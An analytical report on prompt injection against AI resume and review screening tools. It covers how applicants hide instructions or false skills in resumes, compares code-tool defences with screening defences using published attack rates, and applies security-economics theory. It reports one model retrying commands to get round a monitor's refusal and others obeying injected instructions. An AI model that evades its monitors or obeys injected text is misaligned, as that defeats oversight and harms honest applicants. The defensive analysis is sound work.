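# Why hiring, admissions and reviewing tools lack prompt-injection protection, and who pays

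## Screening tools, injected text and the people involved

Many employers now run job applications through screening tools built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. These tools score, rank or summarise each applicant, often before a recruiter opens the file. Similar tools exist for student applications and for the papers that scientists submit to journals and conferences. The people being judged write the documents that these tools process, and some try to exploit this. For example, an applicant can add text to a resume that recruiters won't notice but the model will process, in the hope of a better score. Putting text in a document to change what a language model does with it is called prompt injection. Willison and others coined the term independently in the summer of 2022, according to The Economist, as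 quoted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025).

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote that defences against prompt injection may exist for code review, where a model checks changes to software, but are often absent from resume screening and from peer review, the vetting of scientific papers by other scientists. This tentative claim was the motive for their experiment, not its result. In the experiment, hidden text often raised a candidate's rating, but the researchers tested language models with a prompt they had written themselves. They did not test the products that employers buy, so the experiment cannot establish whether those products lack protection.

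### One resume, from file to score

A resume that arrives as a PDF for an IT support job will usually end up in an applicant tracking system, the database in which recruiters keep applications. A screening tool may process it first. The job site Indeed, for example, advertises a product that scores applicants before they reach the employer's own system. The screening tool starts by converting the PDF to plain text, which keeps the characters but discards most of the information about their position, font, size and colour. Some tools then remove personal details. Talent Fit, which is available in the recruiting systems Lever, JazzHR and Jobvite, anonymises the resume in this way, according to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*.

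Next the tool assembles a prompt, the complete text sent to the model, which contains the tool's instructions, the job description or a list of criteria, and the resume. Talent Fit instructs the model to act as a recruiter and evaluate the candidate's fit on skills and experience. The tool uses only the resume from the application, and it reruns the comparison if the employer edits the job description.

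Screening tools differ in what they return. Mu and colleagues describe screening as a function, f(J, R) → y, where J is the job description, R is the resume and y is one of three labels: not a match, a potential match or a strong match. Ashby, a vendor of recruiting software, has its model search each resume for evidence on every criterion the employer has set and return "Meets" or "Does not Meet". A tool can also compare applicants directly. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, put a job description and ten resumes into a single prompt and required the model to return all ten in strict order. Injected text can affect only its own author's label if each resume goes to the model alone, but when ten share a prompt, it can also change how the model treats the other nine.

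Older systems searched for exact terms and scored a resume by how often the terms occurred, as *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes. Newer ones can compare meanings and give credit for equivalent experience described in different words. A tool for admissions or peer review can follow the same steps, with a personal statement or manuscript in place of the resume and admission criteria or a review form in place of the job description.

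### Why the model does not keep its instructions apart from the resume

Database programmers have solved a similar problem. If a website pastes a visitor's words into a database command, the visitor can type in a command of their own, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's words to the database separately, as data that the database engine can never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect the same solution for language models. In the article's example, the developer of a recruiting tool intends one part of the prompt as an instruction (score this CV) and another as data (the CV), but the model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far.

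Vendors can mark the parts of a prompt with labels and delimiters, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking by the style of the writing rather than by the labels. A model may therefore give the operator's authority to a resume passage that sounds like the tool's operator.

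Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "should" gets the same numbers whether the vendor or the applicant wrote it. Suppose that someone sees only such a representation and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

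½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' representations lie. It is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is still wrong one time in twenty. The error disappears only when there is no overlap at all, and instructions and resumes share a great many words.

This proof has limits when applied to resume scores. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, the overlap in the model's deeper representations, where context has changed the numbers. Their main theorem concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory, but they don't list scoring a candidate among them. They also exempt systems whose design enforces the separation, such as those with a separate encoder for untrusted text or a program outside the model that decides which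 actions to allow. The structural point still applies to screening, because nothing in an ordinary language model marks the resume as evidence to weigh and never as an order to follow.

People who build and defend these systems hold much the same view. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that OpenAI thinks prompt injection can probably never be fully eliminated. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Models are getting better at resisting it, as the title of Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, indicates for one of them. The lack of a complete fix does not excuse a vendor that does nothing. David C advises people to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider doing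 without a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

### What the recruiter does not see

A screening tool works from text that a converter extracts from the resume file, and this can include text that a recruiter cannot see on the page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. The paper describes text that matches the background colour, is too small to notice, lies beyond the edge of the page or behind another element, or is in a layer that the viewer does not display. Some text is hidden by accident through formatting, so hidden text is a reason for suspicion but not proof of cheating.

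Applicants hide two kinds of text in their applications. An instruction injection is a command to the model, such as a line of tiny type at the foot of the page telling it to rate the applicant highly. A data injection contains no command but adds content that changes the assessment. For example, a bookkeeper might list, in white text, a dozen accounting programs she has never used.

An instruction injection succeeds only if the model treats part of the resume as part of its task. A data injection can succeed even when the model does exactly what the vendor asked, because the model searches for accounting skills and finds the ones that were injected. Even perfect separation of instructions and data would not stop this attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents (models that act through other software), noting that false data can mislead an agent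 even when it follows no outside instruction. A hidden list of skills will also fool a program that only counts keywords, with no language model involved.

Data injection is close to ordinary lying on a resume, but the recruiter never sees the injected claim, so she cannot question it at interview as she could a visible one. Some cases are borderline, such as a single sentence of praise for the candidate that Baxi and colleagues tested. It states no qualification, but it belongs with data injection because it gives no order either.

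### Who can see what, and who can change it

The model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the underlying model. That training largely determines how readily the model follows instructions inside a document. The provider usually knows little about any particular employer's criteria, and less about whom the employer hires.

The vendor builds the screening tool on that model and sells it. It is better placed than any other party to find hidden text, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions, picks the converter and can compare the converted text with an image of the page. It may also handle many employers' resumes at once, which is how hireEZ could supply Zhang and colleagues with nearly 200,000 resumes.

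The buyer is the employer, university, journal or conference that uses the tool. In Talent Matching, a product from the vendor Greenhouse, the buyer selects the criteria and their weights, and the product sorts candidates into categories from strong to limited. According to Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide*, the recruiter sees a score, highlights from the resume and the skills that matched. The product does not reject anyone automatically, and it sends candidates it cannot score to manual review. The buyer therefore makes the decision and can open the original file at any time, but normally cannot see the converter or any defences the vendor has built. In a prototype from the United Nations University (UNU), however, the user chooses both the underlying model and the evaluation prompt, and so takes on part of the vendor's role.

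Someone who injects text has complete control over one file but very little information. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that automated screening is common but cannot see the employer's system, its prompt or how it converts files, and cannot test text against it. Employers may tell applicants that they use AI, though in Greenhouse's product the buyer has to switch this notice on. An applicant who is invited to interview will also find it hard to tell whether the injected text worked, because the invitation might have come anyway.

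Honest rivals are in the weakest position. They can change only their own resumes, and they usually see only an invitation or a rejection. Greenhouse explains that a buyer can include the match score and the reasoning behind it in the file that candidates receive when they ask for their data, and can let candidates opt out of AI scoring and go to manual review. A rival can then learn their own score, but nothing about the injected resume that may have beaten it. In a strict ranking like the one that Baxi and colleagues used, an applicant who climbs four places pushes the others down by four places in total. Where the tool gives each resume a label, an undeserved "strong match" doesn't harm a rival until interview slots run short. The defence can also harm rivals if it makes the tool stricter and causes false rejections of honest applicants. Injectors and rivals are both screened by a tool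 they neither chose nor bought.

### Defences, and the long tail

Defences fall into five groups. Cleaning the input means reducing each file to plain text and removing markup, off-screen text and zero-size text before the model receives it. Detecting hidden text means looking for content that the converter extracts but the page does not show. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this, and hireEZ uses both in its production systems. Training the model means giving it documents that contain stray instructions until it learns to ignore them. Limiting what the model may do means withholding tools and information that a successful injection could use to cause harm. Human review means having a person check the result. The University of Michigan, in its *Resume Screening* guidance, tells hiring managers to verify AI-generated summaries against the original application.

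Human review can catch data injection, but only if the reviewer checks the visible page and notices that the bookkeeper's dozen programs are not there. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) cautions that tired or overloaded people approve actions they should have stopped.

Limits on what the model may do offer the strongest guarantees, but they suit code tools better than screening tools. A code tool, a product that reads, writes or reviews software, can often run commands. Someone who plants text in public code may want the tool to install a malicious package or send out secrets, and a design that blocks those actions defeats the attack even if the text fools the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design for resumes. A separate instance of the model processes each resume and returns only fixed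 fields, such as years of experience, and a later step ranks the candidates from those fields. This prevents text in one resume from disparaging the other applicants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a resume can still inflate its own entry, and add that a particularly good-looking resume would do the same. An applicant who attacks a screening tool wants a better score, and a limit cannot stop the tool from giving scores because that is its job.

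General models have a few very large uses, such as chat and programming, and a long tail of specialised ones, each with a small market and little security research. Mu and colleagues place resume screening in this long tail, arguing that earlier studies concentrated on general-purpose applications. The description fits the research better than the market, since Zhang and colleagues call resume screening a widely used application. A specialised use does not always need its own remedy. Mu and colleagues trained a model to recognise stray instructions using general conversations with unrelated requests spliced in, and no resumes, yet the training still gave partial protection when the documents were resumes. General-purpose detectors transferred less well. They had limited success on resumes that Zhang and colleagues had labelled by hand, because the long stretches of ordinary text overwhelmed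 the short injected passage, and the team had to design its own detector for resumes.

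## What product documents show about protections in code tools and screening tools

Mu and colleagues suggested that code review may have defences against prompt injection, while resume screening and peer review often lack them. Developers' documents show that two leading code tools have several layers of protection, although attacks still get through. There is much less public evidence about screening tools, but at least one vendor, hireEZ, has a defence. Any gap between the two kinds of tool may also have a technical cause, because many protections in code tools stop actions, whereas a screening tool does harm through the score it gives.

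### Protections in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, Anthropic's code tool, carries out tasks that a developer describes in ordinary language by reading files, editing them and running commands on the developer's computer. Injected text can reach it through anything it reads, such as a web page or a file that someone else wrote. In manual mode, it starts with permission only to read. The developer must approve file edits and commands that could change the system, and can approve an action once or allow it from then on. The tool can write only inside the folder where the developer started it. Commands that fetch material from the web need approval by default. When its own web tool fetches a page, the model processes that page in a context window separate from the main conversation, to keep any malicious instructions out of the rest of the work.

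To reduce these requests, Anthropic also offers a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a program in the sandbox can change files only in the working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy server that restricts which sites it may contact. The sandbox does not depend on the model resisting the attack. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, important system files stay out of reach even if an attacker manipulates what Claude Code does. When the tool runs on Anthropic's servers, each session gets its own virtual machine with limited network access. The developer's real GitHub credentials stay outside that machine, and the tool can send changes only to its current branch.

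Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode a classifier, a separate model trained to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, reviews actions in place of the developer. Other classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes, check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Anthropic described this arrangement in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. An attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier that reviews actions.

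OpenAI's code tool, Codex, has a similar mixture of protections. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists safety training against prompt injection, a sandbox and configurable network access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another check, Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can block them. This works only if the first model doesn't try to get around the refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after Auto-review had refused a command. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

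OpenAI trains the model against injection using an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which writes malicious instructions. The model learns to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. When that fails, the sandbox limits the damage.

Anthropic also accepts reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code through HackerOne, a platform for security researchers. In June 2026 it listed a live bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, among its tests of prompt injection. But Anthropic warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks" and holds developers responsible for reviewing the commands they approve. Claude Code also skips some checks when it runs without a person at the keyboard, such as asking developers to confirm that they trust a new codebase.

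### How often attacks on code tools succeed

For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade trains on 40 coding scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. In September Anthropic reported results for an older version of Shade and for a stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before responding:

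| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. The test also measured only the probes, so the figures don't account for attacks that a sandbox or an action classifier would have stopped afterwards. In a separate browser-use test, Anthropic switched on the action classifier as well as the probes, and the success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% to zero.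 That test was easier in one respect, because the attacks came from earlier work against an older model and did not adapt to the new one.

Fable 5.1's high attack success rates in the coding tests come largely from an interaction between safeguards. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier is meant to prevent people from misusing the model for hacking. When a request triggers it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, including all those where the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and none of those attacks succeeded. The two models may not have faced equally difficult attacks, because the classifier determined which model got which request. Still, a safeguard against misuse by the user appears to have made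 the tool easier for a third party to hijack.

A low success rate can also reflect a weak attacker. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no extra safeguards. By September, the stronger version of Shade was succeeding in about nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5, a newer model. These results don't show that Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.6, because the attacker had also changed.

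Gray Swan also runs a benchmark, a fixed set of tests built from attacks that people submitted to its public competitions. It covers coding, computer use and other software tools, and an attack succeeds if it causes a harmful action such as stealing data, destroying it or making an unauthorised payment. Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases overall and 0.3% in coding. OpenAI reported 8.5% overall for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection, and the sets of attacks differed slightly.

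In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content, which is a failure rate of 0.21%. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

The larger number of attempts therefore explains only part of the difference between 0.21% and the 8.5% in Gray Swan's tests. Another likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the test attacks resembled those Astra had been trained to resist.

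Rates like these describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use, as TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They also go out of date quickly. The companies released newer models in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on the 11th, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on the 17th.

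Researchers have also found flaws outside these planned tests. One, since patched, affected a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub. OCDevel describes how an attack using this flaw got around the sandbox and exposed private information. Code tools have defences, but buyers of screening tools should not assume that those defences solve the security problem.

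### The public record on screening tools

hireEZ has a documented defence in the two hidden-text detectors from Zhang and colleagues. People also make all of its final screening decisions, according to Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. This evidence comes partly from the vendor, since one author of the study works at hireEZ and another used to be its chief AI scientist, but most of the evidence on Claude Code and Codex comes from their developers too.

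A more important difference is that the study reports no attack success rate. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether injected text changed hiring outcomes. The study therefore shows that hireEZ looks for hidden text, but not how often applicants who inject text still benefit.

One vendor with a defence disproves the claim that all screening tools are unprotected, but it is weak evidence about how common protection is among other hiring vendors, in university admissions or in peer review. A vendor that doesn't mention a defence may still have one. It may consider the subject too technical for its customers, or it may have a security reason for keeping quiet. For example, if a vendor published the smallest font size that its detector ignores, applicants could use that size.

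Someone could establish that a product has no working defence only by inspecting it or by submitting pairs of resumes that are identical except for the injected text. Mu and colleagues compared such pairs, but not in a vendor's product. Tianlong Chen, the former hireEZ scientist, told Kingery that any system that uses AI to score, filter or decide could face similar attacks, including systems for reviewing conference papers. His warning is a reason to test these systems, but it doesn't show that any particular product lacks a defence.

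Some documented features that might look like defences against injection are probably of little use for that purpose. Greenhouse leaves candidates it cannot score for manual review, but a resume with a hidden list of skills would probably get a good score and so avoid that review. Talent Fit's anonymisation may reduce bias but would leave the hidden list in place. These features don't show whether either product also checks for hidden text.

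The table compares the three products with documented defences.

| Product | Protection at the input or in the model | Protection after the model responds | Published test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Probes for injected instructions | Permission requests or an action classifier; sandbox; network limits | 12.80% of attempts by the stronger attacker succeeded in coding tests of Fable 5.1 with probes |
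| Codex | Model training against injection | Sandbox; Auto-review; configurable network access | 8.5% success within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra across coding, computer use and other tools |
| hireEZ | Two hidden-text detectors | Final decision by a person | No attack success rate, because the study did not test the effect on outcomes |

Even these few products differ clearly in what their makers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often attacks succeed and describe the test conditions in some detail. An employer comparing hireEZ with a competitor has no equivalent figure for hireEZ. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic and OpenAI make both the code tool and the model inside it, and they already test each new model before release. A screening vendor that buys its model from one of them has to set up its own test.

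### Blocking an action and protecting a judgement

Suppose a developer asks a code tool to fix a bug. A borrowed file contains a comment with instructions to send the developer's access keys to an outside server, and the model writes a command to do so. The developer or an action classifier can still refuse the command, and if it runs, the proxy server can block the connection. None of these checks depends on knowing why the model wrote the command. Fixing a bug hardly ever involves sending keys to a stranger, so the action itself is suspicious.

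Suppose hidden text in a resume leads the model to rate the applicant a strong match. A sandbox can stop the tool from opening other files or connecting to the internet, but the false rating still reaches the recruiter the same way an accurate one would. Asking the recruiter to approve the rating wouldn't help either, because she could judge it only by assessing the candidate herself, which is the work she bought the tool to avoid. A classifier that sees only the rating can't tell that it is false, because good candidates get strong matches too. To find the correct rating, the classifier would have to screen the applicant again.

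Mu and colleagues draw much the same distinction between attacks on the evaluation process and attacks that aim to run code or take over an agent. This distinction suggests an explanation for weaker protection in screening tools that has nothing to do with money. Code tools can do dangerous things, so their developers invested in controlling actions, and those controls do little to protect scores. If this were the whole explanation, screening tools would have weaker protection even if vendors paid for every mistake their products made.

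However, the same problem arises in code tools. Mu and colleagues compared resume screening with code review, which also produces an opinion. A dishonest contributor could add a comment claiming that the security team has already approved a change. If the comment leads the model to recommend the change, the failure is a bad judgement, which a sandbox would not prevent. Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions, so the published rates don't cover this failure, which is the closest parallel to resume screening. Developers may be able to catch a bad recommendation later by running and testing the software, but an applicant rejected at screening gets no comparable second test.

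Screening tools can also do harm through the actions they take, and the protections from code tools are useful against this. If a tool can open other applicants' files or send emails, a resume might contain instructions to reveal a rival's salary history. Restricting the tool's access would prevent this, but it would not prevent an inflated score.

OpenAI tested models on a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, which it had filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the harmful instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra's result is good for a tool that acts on a user's behalf, because reading malicious text does no harm if the model doesn't obey it. The same result would not be enough for a screening model, because a data injection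 contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

### Defences that carry over to screening

Training against injection is the easiest protection for a screening vendor to acquire because it comes with the model, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. In tests without probes, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in about 19% of attempts against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and about 91% against Opus 5. The model that best resists injection in coding may not be the best at ignoring instructions in resumes. These tests did not measure resume scores, so a vendor would have to repeat the comparison on its own task.

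Vendors can also mark the resume as untrusted text and scan it before scoring. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft sets untrusted input apart with a technique called spotlighting and also uses a detection product called Prompt Shields. Neither depends on blocking an action, so both could be applied before a model scores a resume. But they are unlikely to stop a hidden list of skills, because they target instructions. More than 90% of the injected text that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction.

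Comparing the visible page with the extracted text can catch both hidden commands and hidden false qualifications, because it detects text that a person can't see, regardless of what it means. This makes it better suited to resumes than most of the protections in code tools.

A simpler option is to put a warning in the prompt. Mu and colleagues tried a single rule that told the model to classify anyone trying to cheat the system as not a match. If the model wrongly suspects an honest applicant under this rule, it rejects them, and the applicant is unlikely to learn why. A mistaken block in a code tool is usually less serious, because the developer sees that the command has failed and can approve it or find another way. Screening vendors therefore have a technical reason to be more careful about false alarms than the makers of code tools. This is a stronger argument against automatic rejection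 than against detection, since a vendor could send suspicious resumes to a person instead.

Bug bounties and published tests also apply to screening tools. A vendor could set up fictional jobs and pay outsiders for resumes whose hidden text improves their score. It would have to score each resume with and without the hidden text, because a high score alone doesn't show that the text caused it. Applicants can make fewer attempts than Shade, so a realistic test would limit the number of attempts. But a vendor processes many applications, and a trick that works once can spread among applicants. A useful report would therefore give both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of jobs for which at least one attempt succeeds, as Anthropic does for its coding scenarios.

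The researchers Kingery interviewed recommend combining more robust models, monitoring of inputs while the system runs, and tools that locate hidden prompts. All three protect the judgement before the recruiter sees it. The technical explanation therefore explains why screening tools lack sandboxes and permission requests, but not why a tool would fail to check resumes for hidden text. hireEZ has already built that check into a working product.

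### Who is hurt, and who notices

When someone hijacks a code tool, the first victim is usually the person using it. To show why its sandbox matters, Anthropic gives the example of an attacker stealing the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The developer who loses those keys also chose the tool or works for the company that did, and has a direct reason to demand better protection. The failure is often visible too. A strange command may appear in a permission request, files may go missing, and Anthropic logs every operation in Claude Code's cloud sessions. But a thief can copy a key without leaving an obvious sign, and compromised software can later harm the developer's customers.

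When injected text inflates an applicant's score in a screening tool, the employer may waste an interview or hire the wrong person. The honest applicant who would have had that interview misses out, though they didn't choose the tool. Neither can easily tell that anything went wrong, because a high score with a list of matching skills looks the same whether or not the skills are real.

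## Theory: why those who could protect a tool may not bear the loss

A tool's vendor could protect it against hidden text but loses little when it fails. The loss falls on the honest applicant who is pushed out, who could have done nothing about the tool. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to missing technology. He wrote that one should expect problems when the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

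Medical record systems are a close parallel to hiring tools. Hospital directors and insurance companies buy the systems, and they care about accounts, costs and research. Patients, whose privacy is at stake, have no part in the purchase. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, trace the American health privacy law HIPAA to this mismatch. But a banking case did the most to start the field of information security economics.

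### The cash machines

A cash machine can record which card someone used and whether they typed the right PIN, but not who they were. Customers sometimes find "phantom withdrawals" on their statements, which they are sure they never made. Because the customer has only her word against the bank's log, the outcome usually depends on which of them has to prove the other wrong.

A court in the United States decided this in the customer's favour, as *Liability and Computer Security* (Anderson, 1994) recounts. Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account, and the bank replied that she must have made them. The judge held that Citibank could not simply claim that its systems were infallible, because this left her with "an unmeetable burden of proof". After that, American banks had to refund a disputed electronic debit within 30 days unless they could prove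 that the claim was an attempted fraud. British bankers thought such a rule would bring huge numbers of false claims, but in the United States these cost each bank only about $15,000 a year.

British banks went on insisting that their systems could not be wrong. When customers complained, the banks said the customers were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card. A new code of practice nominally moved the burden of proof to the banks, but they thought it enough to say that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at that place and time. Yet the banks admitted to one error in every 34,000 transactions. With about a billion transactions a year, Britain could expect some 30,000 phantom withdrawals and other malfunctions annually.

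Customers who complained could face prosecution. One police constable came home from holiday to an empty account and disputed six withdrawals, and his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. At the trial it emerged that the bank had no security management, that it had not investigated between 150 and 200 other disputed transactions, and that the manager who vouched for the system had written it himself twenty years earlier. The court still initially convicted the constable.

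Anderson found that British banks spent more on preventing fraud than American banks did, even though American banks paid for fraud and British banks mostly didn't. British banks bought hardware security modules, special devices for handling PINs, while most American banks just encrypted PINs in software, yet the British banks suffered more fraud.

British banks spent much of their security money on the wrong problem. Most frauds exploited blunders in how banks designed and ran their systems, not weak encryption. According to *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015), some banks printed the full account number on receipts, which helped thieves who watched customers type their PINs. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) estimated that if a bank with 50,000 employees issued cards and PINs through its branches, staff might steal them about twice every working day. A security module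 prevents neither kind of theft, but a bank could point to it when a customer complained. American banks had no such use for the modules and generally didn't buy them. They installed cameras in high-risk areas, which can show who made a withdrawal.

Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the pattern puzzled him until 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that it was a case of moral hazard, the carelessness of people who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they had little reason to look for the faults behind them.

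The two countries differed in more than the burden of proof, so the comparison is not an experiment. Norway provides a partial check, because better cards there did not make the banks more careful. Norwegian banks also left customers to prove their case, and they had spent millions on issuing smartcards to everyone. Thieves still stole cards from offices at the University of Trondheim and used them in the town. The card limits should have allowed no more than 11,000 kroner, but a thief got 18,000. The banks refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to refund the rest.

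This suggests that a large security budget for screening software may go on whatever looks good in a dispute. A vendor could pay for a certificate covering its servers and passwords, and satisfy an employer's purchasing department, without ever checking a resume for white text. Honest applicants are also worse placed than the British bank customers were, because they can't see how hidden text has hurt them. The bank customers could see the missing money on their statements, and 2,000 people eventually sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds.

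### Losses that fall on other people

Some losses fall on outsiders from the start, so nobody has to shift them. Varian's *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000) describes vandals who took over poorly protected university computers and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The universities found this a nuisance, but they didn't bear most of the cost. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Anderson relates Varian's point with illustrative figures: a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly even $1 to stop vandals using the machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

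In hiring, the firm that buys the tool and the displaced applicant lose different things. Suppose hidden text wins a payroll clerk's job for an applicant whose work is worth $3,000 a year less than that of the rival who would have been hired. The firm would pay either of them $45,000 a year, so it is $3,000 a year worse off. If the rival spends four months finding another job at the same salary, she loses $15,000 in pay. She would lose that $15,000 even if the two were equally good and the firm lost nothing.

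Hidden text is also most likely to change the result in close contests, because a small rise in the score is enough. The buyer tends to lose least in these cases, since the candidates are nearly equal. A completely unqualified applicant who used hidden text could do the firm more damage, but an interview will often expose them. The vendor is best placed to find hidden text, but it loses nothing directly in either case and suffers only if the buyer discovers what happened and blames the tool. The person hurt most is the applicant who lost the place, and they deal with the buyer, not the vendor.

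The size of this externality depends on whether the injector's gain counts. Economists have compared insecure computers to air pollution, but this case differs because the injector got the job that the rival lost. An economist adding up the effects on society might subtract the injector's gain from the rival's loss. That would leave the poorer match, the wasted interviews, and the effort put into cheating and catching cheats, which could come to much less than $15,000. Someone who gives no weight to gains from cheating would count the rival's loss in full. On either view, the buyer has no financial reason to consider the rival's loss.

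Protection can also benefit people who don't have it. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, an anti-theft system for cars. Once enough car owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply because the trade in stolen cars had become too risky. Detecting hidden text could work the same way. Applicants who hide text without knowing which employers check for it risk getting caught with every application, so one vendor's detector may deter them from trying it on another vendor's customers. The vendor that built the detector has no way to charge those customers for the benefit.

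### How much a buyer would spend

Bearing only part of the loss doesn't mean spending nothing. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Their model uses these quantities:

- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
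- λ is the money the firm loses if an attack succeeds.
- L is tλ, the loss weighted by the probability of an attack.
- z is the amount the firm spends on extra security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

Without extra security the firm expects to lose vL. Its expected net benefit from spending z is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus the cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that the firm cares only about average outcomes. It should then keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar.

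To get an explicit answer, they need a formula for S. One that they use is v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective the spending is. When β is 1, the best amount to spend is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

or nothing, if this comes out negative. For this family of formulas, and for another in which S is v^(αz + 1), they proved that the best spend is always less than vL/e. As e is about 2.718, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without extra protection. When β is 1 the ceiling is lower. Writing x for αvL, the best spend as a share of the expected loss is (√x − 1)/x, which peaks at 25% when x is 4.

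Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for other formulas, and they warned that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both worked, tests in several settings have at least partially confirmed the model. An employer still can't get the value of α for a resume screener from this work, so the model is better for comparing incentives than for setting a budget.

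The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an attack is certain to come, v is 0.2 and α is 0.001, so spending z dollars on protection lowers the attack's probability of success to 0.2/(0.001z + 1). A successful attack costs the buyer $50,000 and everyone together, including the buyer, $500,000.

| | Counting only the buyer's loss | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if an attack succeeds | $50,000 | $500,000 |
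| Expected loss with no extra protection | $10,000 | $100,000 |
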